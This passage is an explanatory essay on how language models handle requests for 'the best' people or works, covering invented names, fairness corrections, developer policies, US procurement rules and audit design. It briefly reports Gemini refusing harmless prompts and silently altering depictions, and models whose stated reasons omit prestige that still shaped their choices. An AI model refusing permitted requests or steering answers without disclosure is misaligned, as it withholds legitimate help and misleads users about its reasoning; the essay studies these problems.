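All three models scored significantly higher for the highly cited researchers. Kalhor and Mashhadi attribute this mainly to bibliographies. A paper lists its authors once, but every later paper that cites it lists them again, so the names of a much-cited team appear many times in the training text. On this account, a model may learn little about a physicist whose work is excellent but rarely cited.

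The researchers found no significant gap in clinical medicine, for DeepSeek R1 in sub-Saharan Africa, or for Mixtral in North Africa. They read these exceptions as signs of more balanced training data. Equal scores could also mean that a model had little information about either group, which would help neither. The comparison also left out cases where a model declined to answer or gave a list with no support in the databases. If such failures were more common for obscure researchers, the real gap is larger.

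In an earlier study of co-authors, the same researchers found no evidence of gender bias in the names that models produced. But the models produced too many Asian and White names, and their answers about researchers from those groups were more accurate. A model's lack of accurate information may therefore make ethnic balance harder to achieve than gender balance, at least in this task.

### Checking the names

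A program can remove invented names by looking each one up in a database, but this alone would undo part of the correction. In the example of five A and five B authors, it would leave about 4.75 from A and 3.5 from B. To end up with five real authors from each group, the model would have to propose about seven from B and between five and six from A. The program could then fill the gaps from the extra names.

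Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend a design along these lines, which separates proposing candidates from matching them to records and tracks the evidence for each. They also suggest having models retrieve names from scholarly sources instead of the open web. They haven't tested either idea, so a system with better records might still improve both factuality and parity.

Checking names against a database can also reject real people. A physicist who publishes elsewhere can fail a check against APS journals, as would a novelist missing from a library catalogue. If the database has fewer records for the group that the correction is meant to help, checking will remove real people along with the invented ones. It is safer to mark an unmatched name for further checking than to delete it.

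Even perfect records wouldn't remove the loss of merit that can come from taking half the list from a group with only 20 authors.

### When fairness to authors costs readers

A correction that gives authors fairer exposure can also give readers worse recommendations. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021), which treats readers and the makers of the items as two groups with competing interests. They showed that giving each item exposure in proportion to its merit can leave readers worse off while making exposure more unequal.

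A small invented case shows how. Two readers each receive one recommendation, either novelist X or novelist Y.

| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Giving each reader their favourite produces a total value of 2, and each novelist gets one recommendation. But X's total value to the two readers is 1.5, while Y's is 1. Exposure in proportion to those totals would give X an average of 1.2 recommendations and Y 0.8. Reader 2 must therefore get X a fifth of the time, which cuts that reader's average value from 1 to 0.9. The readers are worse off in total, the novelists' exposure is no longer equal, and only X gains.

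The problem arises because the readers have different tastes. If they all agreed, giving everyone the best novelist would already make exposure as unequal as possible, and the proportional rule couldn't make it worse. The case therefore matters more for a chatbot that adapts its lists to each user than for a single ranking that everyone sees.

Do and colleagues propose judging a policy by how it treats the worst-off. They rank people from the one who gets least to the one who gets most, then add up what the first person gets, what the first two get, and so on. These running totals form a *generalised Lorenz curve*. They call a policy unfair if another policy would raise the curve for readers or for authors at some point without lowering either curve anywhere.

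The proportional rule fails this test in the example. Its running totals are 0.9 and 1.9 for readers and 0.8 and 2 for novelists. Giving each reader their favourite produces totals of 1 and 2 for both groups, which are higher in three cases and equal in the fourth.

To find policies that pass, Do and colleagues maximise a score of the form

(1 − λ) × Σ ψ(value to each reader) + λ × Σ ψ(exposure of each author)

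The function ψ rises more slowly as its input grows, as a square root does. If ψ is a square root, raising an author's exposure from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. The method therefore favours those who have least. A higher λ puts more weight on authors, and ψ can differ between readers and authors. Any λ strictly between 0 and 1 produces a policy that passes the test, so wasteful policies are ruled out, but whoever runs the system must still decide how to weigh readers against authors.

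In experiments on recommending music and friends, the method raised the value that the worst-off users received while reducing total value less than competing rules did. Equality alone can be a poor guide in such systems. Do and colleagues showed that when people are recommended to one another, as on a dating site, a rule of equal satisfaction can make every user worse off, even those who were already worst off, because it can achieve equality by reducing people's satisfaction.

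Ordinary rankings have one protection against this on the authors' side, because total exposure is fixed and whatever one author loses another gains. A language model's list lacks that protection because an invented author can take a place. In the earlier example of a model that knows A better than B, when the list changes from eight places for A and two for B to five each, real A authors lose 2.85 places on average and real B authors gain 2.1. Invented authors take the other 0.75.

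## What should a model do when asked for the best?

Better records can stop a model from inventing people, but someone still has to decide which real people belong on the list. Most users who ask for "the best" don't say by what standard, so the model has to supply one, ask for one or refuse. The table sets out eight options.

| Option | Claim | Strongest reason | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
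| Mirror the record | Each group has the share it had among those who did the work | It gives a true picture of who had the chance to take part | A request for the best isn't a request for a sample |
| Report popular acclaim | The public bought or liked these most | It counts many people's opinions, including those whom juries ignore | Early popularity and marketing feed on themselves |
| Report critical acclaim | Informed judges praised these most | The judges have compared many works, and readers can look up a named poll | A small circle of judges can share a prejudice |
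| Adjust for recognition bias | These would lead if critics had treated every group alike | It makes the list more accurate where critics undervalued a group | Nobody knows the size of the bias in most fields |
| Apply a representation floor | At least a set share comes from a given group | It can work without an estimate of the bias | The chosen share may push out better work |
| Give several lists under named criteria | Each list is the best by one standard | Readers see how much depends on the standard | Someone who wanted one answer still has to choose |
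| Ask what the user means | None until the user replies | The user's purpose determines which list is useful | It costs a message, often over a trivial difference |
| Decline to rank | No order is defensible | It avoids false precision and some insults | The user leaves with nothing |

A model can combine several of these approaches. For example, it can follow critical acclaim, reserve two places for neglected authors and explain both choices in one sentence.

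### Gemini's undisclosed correction

In February 2024, Google paused its chatbot Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Google's users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want to see players of only one ethnicity.

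The tuning made no exception for requests "that should clearly not show a range", such as those about a particular historical setting. Besides the Nazi soldiers, Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, according to Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?* Over time the model became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Google's reason for the tuning was sound for the requests it had in mind. A request for "a picture of football players" doesn't call for any particular footballer, so varying the people shown loses no accuracy. But Google applied the same tuning to requests for the founding fathers, which do have right answers.

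Raghavan doesn't mention any notice to users about the tuning. A notice would have helped people understand the odd pictures and perhaps word their requests differently, but it wouldn't have made the pictures accurate. So an adjustment can be wrong even when the developer discloses it.

A hidden adjustment is harder to notice in a list than in a picture. Anyone who knows what George Washington looked like can see when a picture of him is wrong. If a rule replaced Flaubert with Murasaki Shikibu on a list of great novelists, every name would still belong to a great novelist, so few readers would suspect anything. Users caught Google's mistake with images within weeks, but a similar adjustment to book lists could last for years.

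### The most influential scientists of the nineteenth century

A request for the most "influential" people is about the effect they had, which is easier to trace than merit. The case for correction is also different. If prejudice kept people from reading a scientist's work, it reduced her influence as well as her fame, so moving her up the list would make it less accurate.

Gregor Mendel's case shows that the wording of a request matters even when group prejudice isn't involved. He published his experiments on heredity in 1866, but almost nobody saw their importance until 1900. He belongs on a list of nineteenth-century scientists who shaped later biology, but not on a list of those who shaped the science of their own century. A request for the best scientists of the nineteenth century could mean either list, so the model should state which one it has given.

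Adjusting a list is justified where the record credits influence to the wrong person. The fossil hunter Mary Anning supplied geologists with skeletons that they described in print, often without naming her, so her influence was greater than those publications suggest. Correcting this requires evidence about Anning herself rather than a higher ranking for every woman of the period.

For a list of the most influential scientists, the best default is the judgment of historians of science, with a sentence on who could take part in science. That sentence could mention that the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, elected its first women fellows only in 1945. A floor of half would repeat Gemini's mistake if the model presented the list as a plain account of influence. Mirroring doesn't fit because the most influential scientists aren't a sample of all scientists, and popular acclaim would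 measure their fame today rather than their influence.

### The ten best novels

A user who asks for the best novels is asking about merit, so recognition bias matters more here. Prejudice can lower a novel's reputation without making it a worse book, but critical acclaim is still a reasonable starting point. The stakes are low and most of the authors are dead, so the model should answer without first asking what "best" means.

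A model can allow for bias without estimating its size by dividing a list of ten novels into two groups with separate headings. Seven could be novels that critics have admired for generations, and three could be novels that later critics believe earlier ones overlooked. Readers who distrust the correction can skip the second group. The list also doesn't need to be ranked, because even large polls of critics identify a group of admired works more reliably than an order.

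Small changes in wording call for different lists. "Best-loved" points to readers' ratings, and "best to take on holiday" to enjoyment. The film rankings that Jee and Shaw collected also shifted with the wording. Someone who asks for the best of *world* literature is asking for geographical breadth, so setting a minimum for each region follows the request. The "global" lists that Toro Isaza and Kopp collected were mostly American and British, and would have been better answers with such a minimum.

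### Books for a school syllabus

A teacher needs books that work well together, which may not be the ten most acclaimed. If four of those ten are about Victorian England, replacing one with a slightly less celebrated novel from Nigeria may improve the course, because the value of each book depends on what else the pupils will read.

A representation floor is easier to defend on a school reading list than on a list of the greatest novels. The teacher may want pupils to read writers from several backgrounds, and a floor serves that aim without implying anything about who wrote the greatest books. In a course on the history of publishing, however, the reading list might mirror the mix of writers published in the period, so that pupils can see who got into print. The same teacher could reasonably want both lists in the same year.

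The model also lacks more basic information, such as the pupils' age, the country and the exam rules. The most helpful first reply is probably a draft list for a stated age and a question about the exam. The choice matters more than it does for an adult's own reading, because pupils can't stop reading a set book they dislike. And if thousands of teachers accept the same ten titles, each school may have a good syllabus while the country's pupils read fewer authors between them.

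### Five living experts for a panel

The people on this list gain fees, contacts and further invitations that equally good people left off it do not. Lisette Espín-Noboa, who later helped create the benchmark of leading physicists, became interested in the problem while looking for keynote speakers for a workshop in 2021. She told Computer Weekly that she began with Google Scholar, which ranked scientists by citations, and had to go through pages and pages of men. Citations also favour older researchers and those in large disciplines.

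Language models don't yet solve this problem. Espín-Noboa's colleague Daniele Barolo said that when their team asked models for someone with an academic profile similar to a named scientist's, some of the people the models suggested just had similar-looking names. The team tested older versions of Llama, Gemma and a Mistral model, so newer models may do better.

When an organiser asks for the best speakers, the model should usually first ask about the topic, place and language, and who has already agreed to speak, because "best" means very little without those details. Popular acclaim would favour people who are often on television, and critical acclaim would favour prizewinners, who may know little about the topic. Ranking the speakers is also of little use, since the organiser will invite whoever is free.

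The model can then offer more than five names. If 80 of 100 equally qualified experts come from group A and 20 from group B, nearly a third of panels of five picked at random will have no one from group B. With fifteen names, the chance falls to less than 3 percent. The organiser can choose a mixed panel from the fifteen without the model imposing a quota. But Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that models became less accurate as lists got longer, so each name should come with a link to the person's current post and recent work.

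The organiser should decide whether to reserve seats for a group, considering the event's purpose and local law. If the model reserves seats without saying so, the organiser can't take these into account.

### When to decline

Declining doesn't suit any of these four requests, because each has at least one sensible standard. Declining is much better suited to a request such as "Which country has the smartest people?", for which the ranking that Kerche and colleagues got from GPT-4o-mini mainly followed national income. Even then, a model can be more useful by explaining why the available measures don't support a ranking than by simply refusing.

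### Honesty, purpose and scale

Readers can judge a list only if they know what it ranks. They can learn this from a heading such as "Ten novels often praised by critics writing in English", which is only a few words longer than "The ten best novels".

The heading also has to be true. A model that writes from memory hasn't counted any critics' votes, so "according to critics" may overstate the basis for the list. Asking the model how it chose won't settle this, because Jinadu and colleagues found that models could stop mentioning prestige while prestige still affected their choices. A model can build the list from a poll that the reader can open, or say that the list is drawn from memory. If the developer has added a floor, the developer can disclose it.

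A model should also respect the reason for the request. Someone settling a bet about the greatest guitarists wants a short answer, and a model that lectures them on representation is treating an ordinary question as a moral failing. If the user asks for a ranking by record sales, the model should rank by record sales.

The user's wishes count for less when the list affects other people and the same answer goes to millions. Suppose a million organisers each ask a model for five experts on floods, and fifty people are equally well qualified. If the model always gives the same names, five people get a million recommendations each and the other 45 get none. If it picks five at random each time, all fifty get about 100,000 each, and no organiser gets a worse panel. A model with that many users therefore has a reason to vary the names among people of similar merit, but not to lower the standard.

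Scale is also a reason to be cautious about correction. If many editors each guess how far critics undervalued women, their mistakes will partly cancel out, but a developer that builds one guess into a popular model repeats its mistake in every answer.

### Do caveats and questions make answers useless?

The practical objection to this is that people who ask for ten novels haven't asked for a discussion of method. A model that always asked what "best" means would be tiresome, and readers soon learn to skip warnings that appear on every answer.

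A rough calculation helps to separate useful questions from tiresome ones. Let *p* be the chance that the model guesses the right standard, and *c* the effort the user spends on one more message. Asking first always takes *c*. If the model answers first and labels the list, the user needs another message only when the guess was wrong, so the average effort is (1 − *p*)*c*. When *p* is 0.8, that is a fifth of the effort of asking first.

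This assumes that a wrong list does no harm before the user notices. If the expected harm is *h*, asking first is better when

(1 − p)(c + h) > c

which means when *h* is greater than *cp*/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.8, the harm has to be more than four times the cost of a message. A labelled list of novels will rarely reach that. For an expert panel on an unnamed topic, *p* might be 0.3, and a harm of less than half a message would be enough. Invitations to the wrong people cost far more.

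The objection therefore succeeds against routine clarifying questions and long warnings, but not against a short label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, contains similar advice. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York, give the list and mention that there are other Rochesters. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to reply only by asking which Rochester the user means. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

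Some answers can't include a label. If a program requests ten names in a fixed format, a sentence of explanation could break the program. OpenAI tells its models to keep to the format in such cases and proceed despite some ambiguity. The developer can explain the standard in the program's documentation instead.

### Should the user decide?

Espín-Noboa says, "We believe that agency should be on the user, not on the LLM." She gives the Gemini pictures as an example of what can go wrong when companies make sweeping decisions for everyone. Her group hopes to build a tool that lets people describe the person they need in ordinary language and pick the issues that matter to them.

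Users usually know what they want a list for better than a company does. They also make different choices, so letting them decide prevents any one policy from shaping every list.

But many people will not choose an option, so someone has to set a default, and someone has to decide which options the tool offers. Users may also misunderstand an option. An organiser who chooses "most cited" may think it means "best" and never learn that it favours older researchers. The experts whom the organiser never sees have no say in the choice. In the benchmark that Espín-Noboa helped to create, requests for balance lowered factuality, so a tool can offer an option that the model carries out badly.

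Her view is strongest on questions of purpose, such as whether to rank by sales or critical praise, or whether to set a floor. It doesn't extend to facts. A user who asks for ten nineteenth-century scientists, half of them women, should get them, but the model shouldn't add that half of the century's most influential scientists were women.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* has no rule for "best of" lists in its passages on objectivity, fairness, honesty and uncertainty, but several of its rules are relevant. Models should describe the significant views on a disputed subject and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. For novels, this would favour choosing by acclaim. Models also shouldn't steer users through selective emphasis, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user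 believes. A hidden floor would probably break both of these rules.

Two of OpenAI's sample answers come close to rankings. In the Rochester example, the user asks for "popular" colleges and the approved reply begins "Top colleges", as if the two words meant the same. In the other, the user asks for the top three political issues facing the United States, and the model searches the web and reports which issues concern Americans. That answer relies on popular acclaim, and a historian or an economist might have named three different issues.

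The fairness rule is stricter, because neither users nor developers can override it. When a model helps someone make a decision, it shouldn't show preference based on demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI's example is a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, which should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The rule is clear when a model judges the work itself. It gives less guidance on a list of novelists, because critics judged their work long ago and may have underrated some of them because of their demographics. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether an organiser's wish for a mixed panel counts as a requirement of the context.

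In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for American SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. The approved answer gives the figures, then adds one sentence on how wealth and access to good schools affect them. A mirrored list of authors could likewise include one sentence of context.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gave a further reason for openness, arguing that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can challenge unfairness. This applies to experts whom a chatbot never recommends, who usually don't know they are being left out.

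Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It has no specific rule for rankings, but some of its general principles are relevant. Anthropic considers it deceptive for Claude to create a false impression through selective framing, which could include presenting one standard of greatness as the only one. It wants Claude to be even-handed on questions where informed people disagree because of their values, but to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't like it. Anthropic also warns that copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes add up.

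### What the US government asks

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put historical accuracy first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't mention rankings, but one of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers in the pictures it generated.

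Under the order, a developer may not intentionally build in an ideological judgment unless the user prompts it or can readily find it. A floor the user asks for therefore appears acceptable. A default the developer discloses may be too, since vendors can meet the order's openness requirement by publishing documents such as the model's system prompt. A hidden floor is close to what the order calls "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

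Adjusting for recognition bias is harder to classify. The order counts using concepts like unconscious bias as part of DEI, which it treats as an ideology. But if critics did undervalue women's novels, correcting for that makes a list more accurate, and accuracy is the order's stated aim. A vendor could avoid the conflict by leaving the list unchanged and noting that the record is incomplete, a disclosure the order requires where information is lacking.

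*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in December, tells agencies how to apply the order. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and to let staff report answers that break the principles. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

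OMB doesn't mention rankings either, but agencies may also ask how a vendor has told its model to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". A request for the ten best novels fits that description, so an agency could use this provision to find out which standard a model applies.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, turned the principles into contract language in 2026. Its March draft again named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). That draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system complied. The June draft simply required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.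 Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the revised draft, which included the unbiased-AI principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

GSA issued its policy at the start of October, before formal rulemaking and with some changes in response to public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing leaders its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

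These rules apply to government purchases, and the order advises the government to be hesitant about regulating AI in the private market. The rules could still affect public chatbots if a company trains one model for all its customers.

Critics doubt that the rules will make models more neutral. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objected that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to follow the government's definitions of truth and neutrality. For lists, the most likely effect is that a cautious vendor drops a well-supported correction, or even a sentence about who could take part, because a contracting officer might call it ideological.

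## How could a ranking policy be tested?

A laboratory or an outside auditor can test whether a model follows its policy for "best of" lists, mostly by counting. They can also test whether the policy produces good lists, but that requires experts and readers.

### Write down the policy first

The auditor should write down the policy before collecting any lists, because an auditor who picks the reference distribution afterwards can reach almost any verdict. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. It mainly covers tests of what models can do rather than how they tend to behave, but this advice suits both.

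For the pool of 80 A authors and 20 B authors, a policy might be to list ten authors whom critics have praised, include at least two from B, and tell the reader about this minimum. The reference distribution is the recorded pool. The auditor also decides what counts as failure, such as more than one list in twenty having fewer than two B authors.

### Requests that differ by one word

The auditor asks the model for four lists of ten names in each of fifty fields, from novels to bridge engineering: the "best", "most famous", "most influential" and "underrated". Making each request twenty times in each of two languages produces 8,000 lists. If the "best" and "most famous" lists are the same in every field, the model probably isn't separating merit from fame. A list of underrated novelists that repeats the famous ones is plainly wrong.

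Prompts that researchers write themselves can make a model look more consistent than it is. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, 50 times each for Germany and the United States. Answers to the prompts they had written varied less than answers to prompts from two existing collections. About two thirds of the variation in stability lay between individual prompts, while topic, product and country together explained less than 5 percent. A test therefore needs many prompts, including some that real users typed.

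A test also needs separate results for each product. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer, but Perplexity never listed it.

The auditor should keep the settings that users get and record the date, the model version and whether the model searched the web. The auditor should also count refusals separately. Espín-Noboa and Méndez counted refusals over every attempt, including retries, so a model that refused twice and then gave a list did not look as cooperative as one that answered the first time.

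### What to count

A program can measure factuality by extracting the names and looking each one up. People should check a sample of its work. In *Ask Again*, two annotators checked 180 answers and found no errors in the first item, but 1.1 percent of the answers had errors affecting the full list. To measure concentration, the auditor counts the different names and calculates the Gini coefficient of their mentions.

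A test needs two figures for each group's share, one that counts all names equally and one that weights them by exposure. If the two B authors on a list of ten are in the last two places, B has 20 percent of the names but only 13 percent of the exposure under the usual logarithmic weights. If they were in the first two places, B would have 36 percent of the exposure.

The auditor then measures how far these shares are from each reference named in advance. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) compares shares at several depths of a ranking, which can reveal a group that appears only near the end. *hyperFA∗IR* (2025) tests lists against draws from a finite pool instead of tosses of a weighted coin. For the 100 authors, B would be absent from all ten places 10.7 percent of the time with the coin and 9.5 percent of the time with draws from the pool.

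Measuring stability also takes two figures, because a list can keep the same names but change their order. In *Ask Again*, two answers to the same request shared on average 60 percent of their combined items, and 32 percent of pairs had different first items. Eight answers were almost always enough to identify the most frequent first item if it led by at least 40 percentage points. If it led by 10 points or less, eight answers were enough about half the time, and 25 answers about 60 percent of the time. When the lead is small, the auditor should report how often each name comes first instead of naming one as the top choice.

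Finally, the auditor checks whether the stated criterion matches the list. A list headed "most acclaimed by critics" should resemble critics' polls more closely than sales charts. If the policy includes a floor, the answer should mention it.

### How many lists are enough?

Suppose one policy gives B 10 percent of the places and another gives it 20 percent. If every name were an independent draw, an auditor who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would need this many names from each policy:

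n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

Comparing one policy's 10 percent with a fixed reference of 20 percent would take about 108 names.

Twenty lists of ten may be too small a sample because the names are not independent. A model that names one Russian novelist may go on to name others, and the same people return when the auditor repeats the request. The formula for how many independent opinions a group of like-minded readers provides also applies to names. Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the group memberships of any two names given in answer to the same request. The table assumes a ρ of 0.1 and lists of ten.

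| Answers to each request | Names per request | Worth in independent names | Requests needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 8.5 | 24 |
| 20 | 200 | 9.6 | 21 |
| 50 | 500 | 9.8 | 20 |

Repeating a request soon stops helping, because the names it produces can never provide more evidence than 1/ρ, or ten, independent names. The 20 or more requests should also cover different fields, since rewording a question adds little new evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 models' answers to 30 questions and their paraphrases, and found an average similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same question.

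*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats translations of one question as a single cluster. In one reading test, allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large. At that ratio, a test needs about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it first appeared.

A pilot study can estimate the correlation. If it is 0.2 and each request gets 20 answers, the auditor would need 40 fields, so 50 leave some margin. Using the same fields for both policies usually reduces the number of fields needed, because differences between fields partly cancel out. A strict floor also makes testing easier. If every list has exactly two B authors, B's share doesn't vary, and a few lists are enough to show that.

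Collecting more answers makes the result for the fifty chosen fields more precise, but a claim about lists in general requires more fields. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions.

Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Comparing four wordings with each other takes six comparisons, or twelve in two languages. If these were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false alarm among the twelve would be 46 percent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison made, including those left unreported.

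### Blind comparisons and swapped names

To test whether a floor improves merit, experts can compare the authors it brings in with those it pushes out. They read one work by an author from each group, with the names removed, and choose the better one. If they choose the added author's work about half the time, the floor lowers merit little or not at all, by their judgment. Detecting a 60 percent preference takes about 194 independent comparisons. These must cover many authors, because 194 verdicts on the same two novels would show only which of those two the experts prefer.

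Blinding is hard with famous books, since many critics would recognise *Middlemarch* from a page. The auditor can use less familiar works and separately analyse verdicts from experts who recognised the author. Short extracts are harder to recognise, but they test the prose more than the novel as a whole. Experts can also share an old prejudice without seeing a name, if they were trained to look down on the subjects that women usually wrote about.

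Swap tests show whether the model itself responds to names or prestige. The auditor asks it to rank several unpublished works, since it may recognise the text of published classics, then changes the authors' names or publishers and asks again. The auditor should record each work's place on the list as well as whether it appears. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a ranking can score well overall while consistently demoting one version of a candidate.

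Some changes will be random, as some probably were when researchers swapped the credentials on academic papers, so the auditor should also repeat the same request without a swap. If 15 percent of rankings change without a swap and 22 percent change with one, the swap accounts for only about 7 of those 22 percentage points.

A test also needs more than one type of demographic signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race or gender through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit statements. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit statements often produced one. Black users appeared to get more favourable legal advice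 from GPT-5.2 than White users with some signals, and less favourable advice with others. These signals described the person asking, not an author on a list, but an auditor who changes only authors' first names could similarly miss a bias that a short biography would trigger.

### What readers learn from a list

In a reader study, researchers randomly assign people to lists made under different policies and ask how useful they found the lists. Asking a month later whether they have read and enjoyed any of the books gives better evidence than an immediate rating.

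The study also needs a history quiz, because people can like a list that misleads them. After showing readers a list of French painters of the 1850s, researchers could ask whether women could attend the École des Beaux-Arts at the time. After a list of novelists, they could ask what share of English-language fiction from 1850 was written by women. A control group that sees no list would show what people already believed. Detecting a rise in wrong answers from 30 to 40 percent requires about 353 readers in each group.

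The quiz should cover both mistakes that lists can encourage: overrating a group's past opportunities and underrating its talent. Showing each list with and without a sentence of context would test whether the sentence prevents these mistakes.

### AI judges with different standards

Using language models as judges is much cheaper than recruiting experts and readers, but the result depends on the criteria the models are given. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested this with summaries of opinions about hotels, cars and services for Amazon sellers. A model wrote each summary from a small set of reviews or forum posts. One method of choosing the set, the W₁ Minimizer, matched the mix of opinions in the whole collection. Another, DPP, selected as wide a range of opinions as possible.

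Five models then compared each summary with one based on the documents most similar to the question, and at least three had to agree on a winner. Under one instruction, the models received the actual distribution of opinions and favored the summary whose emphasis matched it. Under the other, they favored the summary that covered more viewpoints, even if it gave rare views more than their share of space. The table gives the percentage of 156 comparisons that each method won.

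| Method | Proportional accuracy, 5 documents | Coverage, 5 documents | Proportional accuracy, 10 documents | Coverage, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ Minimizer | 34 | 38 | 30 | 27 |
| DPP | 26 | 35 | 24 | 25 |
| W₁-MMR | 23 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Random choice | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |

With five documents, the W₁ Minimizer led DPP by 8 points on proportional accuracy but only 3 on coverage. With ten, it led by 6 points on proportional accuracy and 2 on coverage. W₁-MMR, which balances the mix of opinions against relevance, was behind DPP on proportional accuracy with five documents but just ahead on coverage.

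These shifts are small, since 5 points is only about eight comparisons. The judges also rated how well each summary was grounded in real experiences, and those results changed even though the instruction on grounding stayed the same. Thakur and colleagues say they changed by no more than 4 points, but their figures for random choice fell by 7, from 15 to 8 percent. Some of the change in the leads may therefore be noise.

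The study didn't test lists of people, but the same ambiguity would arise there. For the pool of 100 authors, a judge that rewards proportional accuracy should prefer eight A authors and two B authors, while one that rewards extra space for minorities could prefer five of each. If an auditor asks a model only whether a list is "fair", the model could apply either standard.

### Guessed labels and skewed references

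Many audits guess people's gender or ethnicity from their names, and the group shares they report are only as accurate as those guesses. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey by Lockhart and colleagues (2023) of 19,924 scholars, in which the best tool misgendered 43 percent of Chinese women. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary scholars.

Such errors can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a tool labels 40 percent of women as men and 5 percent of men as women. A list that is 20 percent women then appears to be 16 percent women, and one that is 10 percent women appears to be 10.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.5, and detecting it takes 592 independent names instead of 196. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) gives an example in which wrong labels completely hide a real skew.

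Leaving out uncertain names doesn't solve the problem. In a test by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about the race of 89.3 percent of the American voters it labelled, but it labelled only half. A conventional tool was right about 94.1 percent of the half it was most confident about. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* reports that confidence cut-offs disproportionately exclude people from regions where the tools are less certain, especially Asian countries.

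Inferring gender from names causes further errors on historical lists. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* points out that some names have changed gender over time. A tool that uses only names would also probably label George Eliot a man. Biographies are a better source for famous people, and self-descriptions for living experts. The auditor should report people whose gender is unknown separately.

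The reference distribution can have the same bias as the list. A canon does, for example, if critics ignored B's authors. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since their target came from people who chose to write reviews. Matching that target removes the bias that the search adds but not the bias in who writes reviews. An audit should therefore include at least one reference from outside the critical record, such as a census or a catalogue of everything published.

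### Single scores and familiar questions

Combining all the results into one score hides a choice about which kind of inequality matters. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, use the generalised entropy index, which separates inequality between groups from inequality within them. One version is

GEI = (1/2n) Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)² − 1]

where xᵢ is author i's exposure, μ is the average exposure and n is the number of authors. A score of 0 means that everyone gets the same exposure.

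The total index can make a policy that excludes group B look far fairer than one that includes it. In the pool of 100, with every place on the list given equal weight, a policy that always names the same eight A authors and two B authors has an index of 4.5, all of it from inequality within the groups. A policy that draws all ten authors at random from A each time has an index of 0.125, all of it from inequality between the groups.

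Even the total depends on whether the index is more sensitive to the least exposed providers or the most exposed. Li and colleagues found that switching from the least to the most exposed often reversed the order of the methods they compared.

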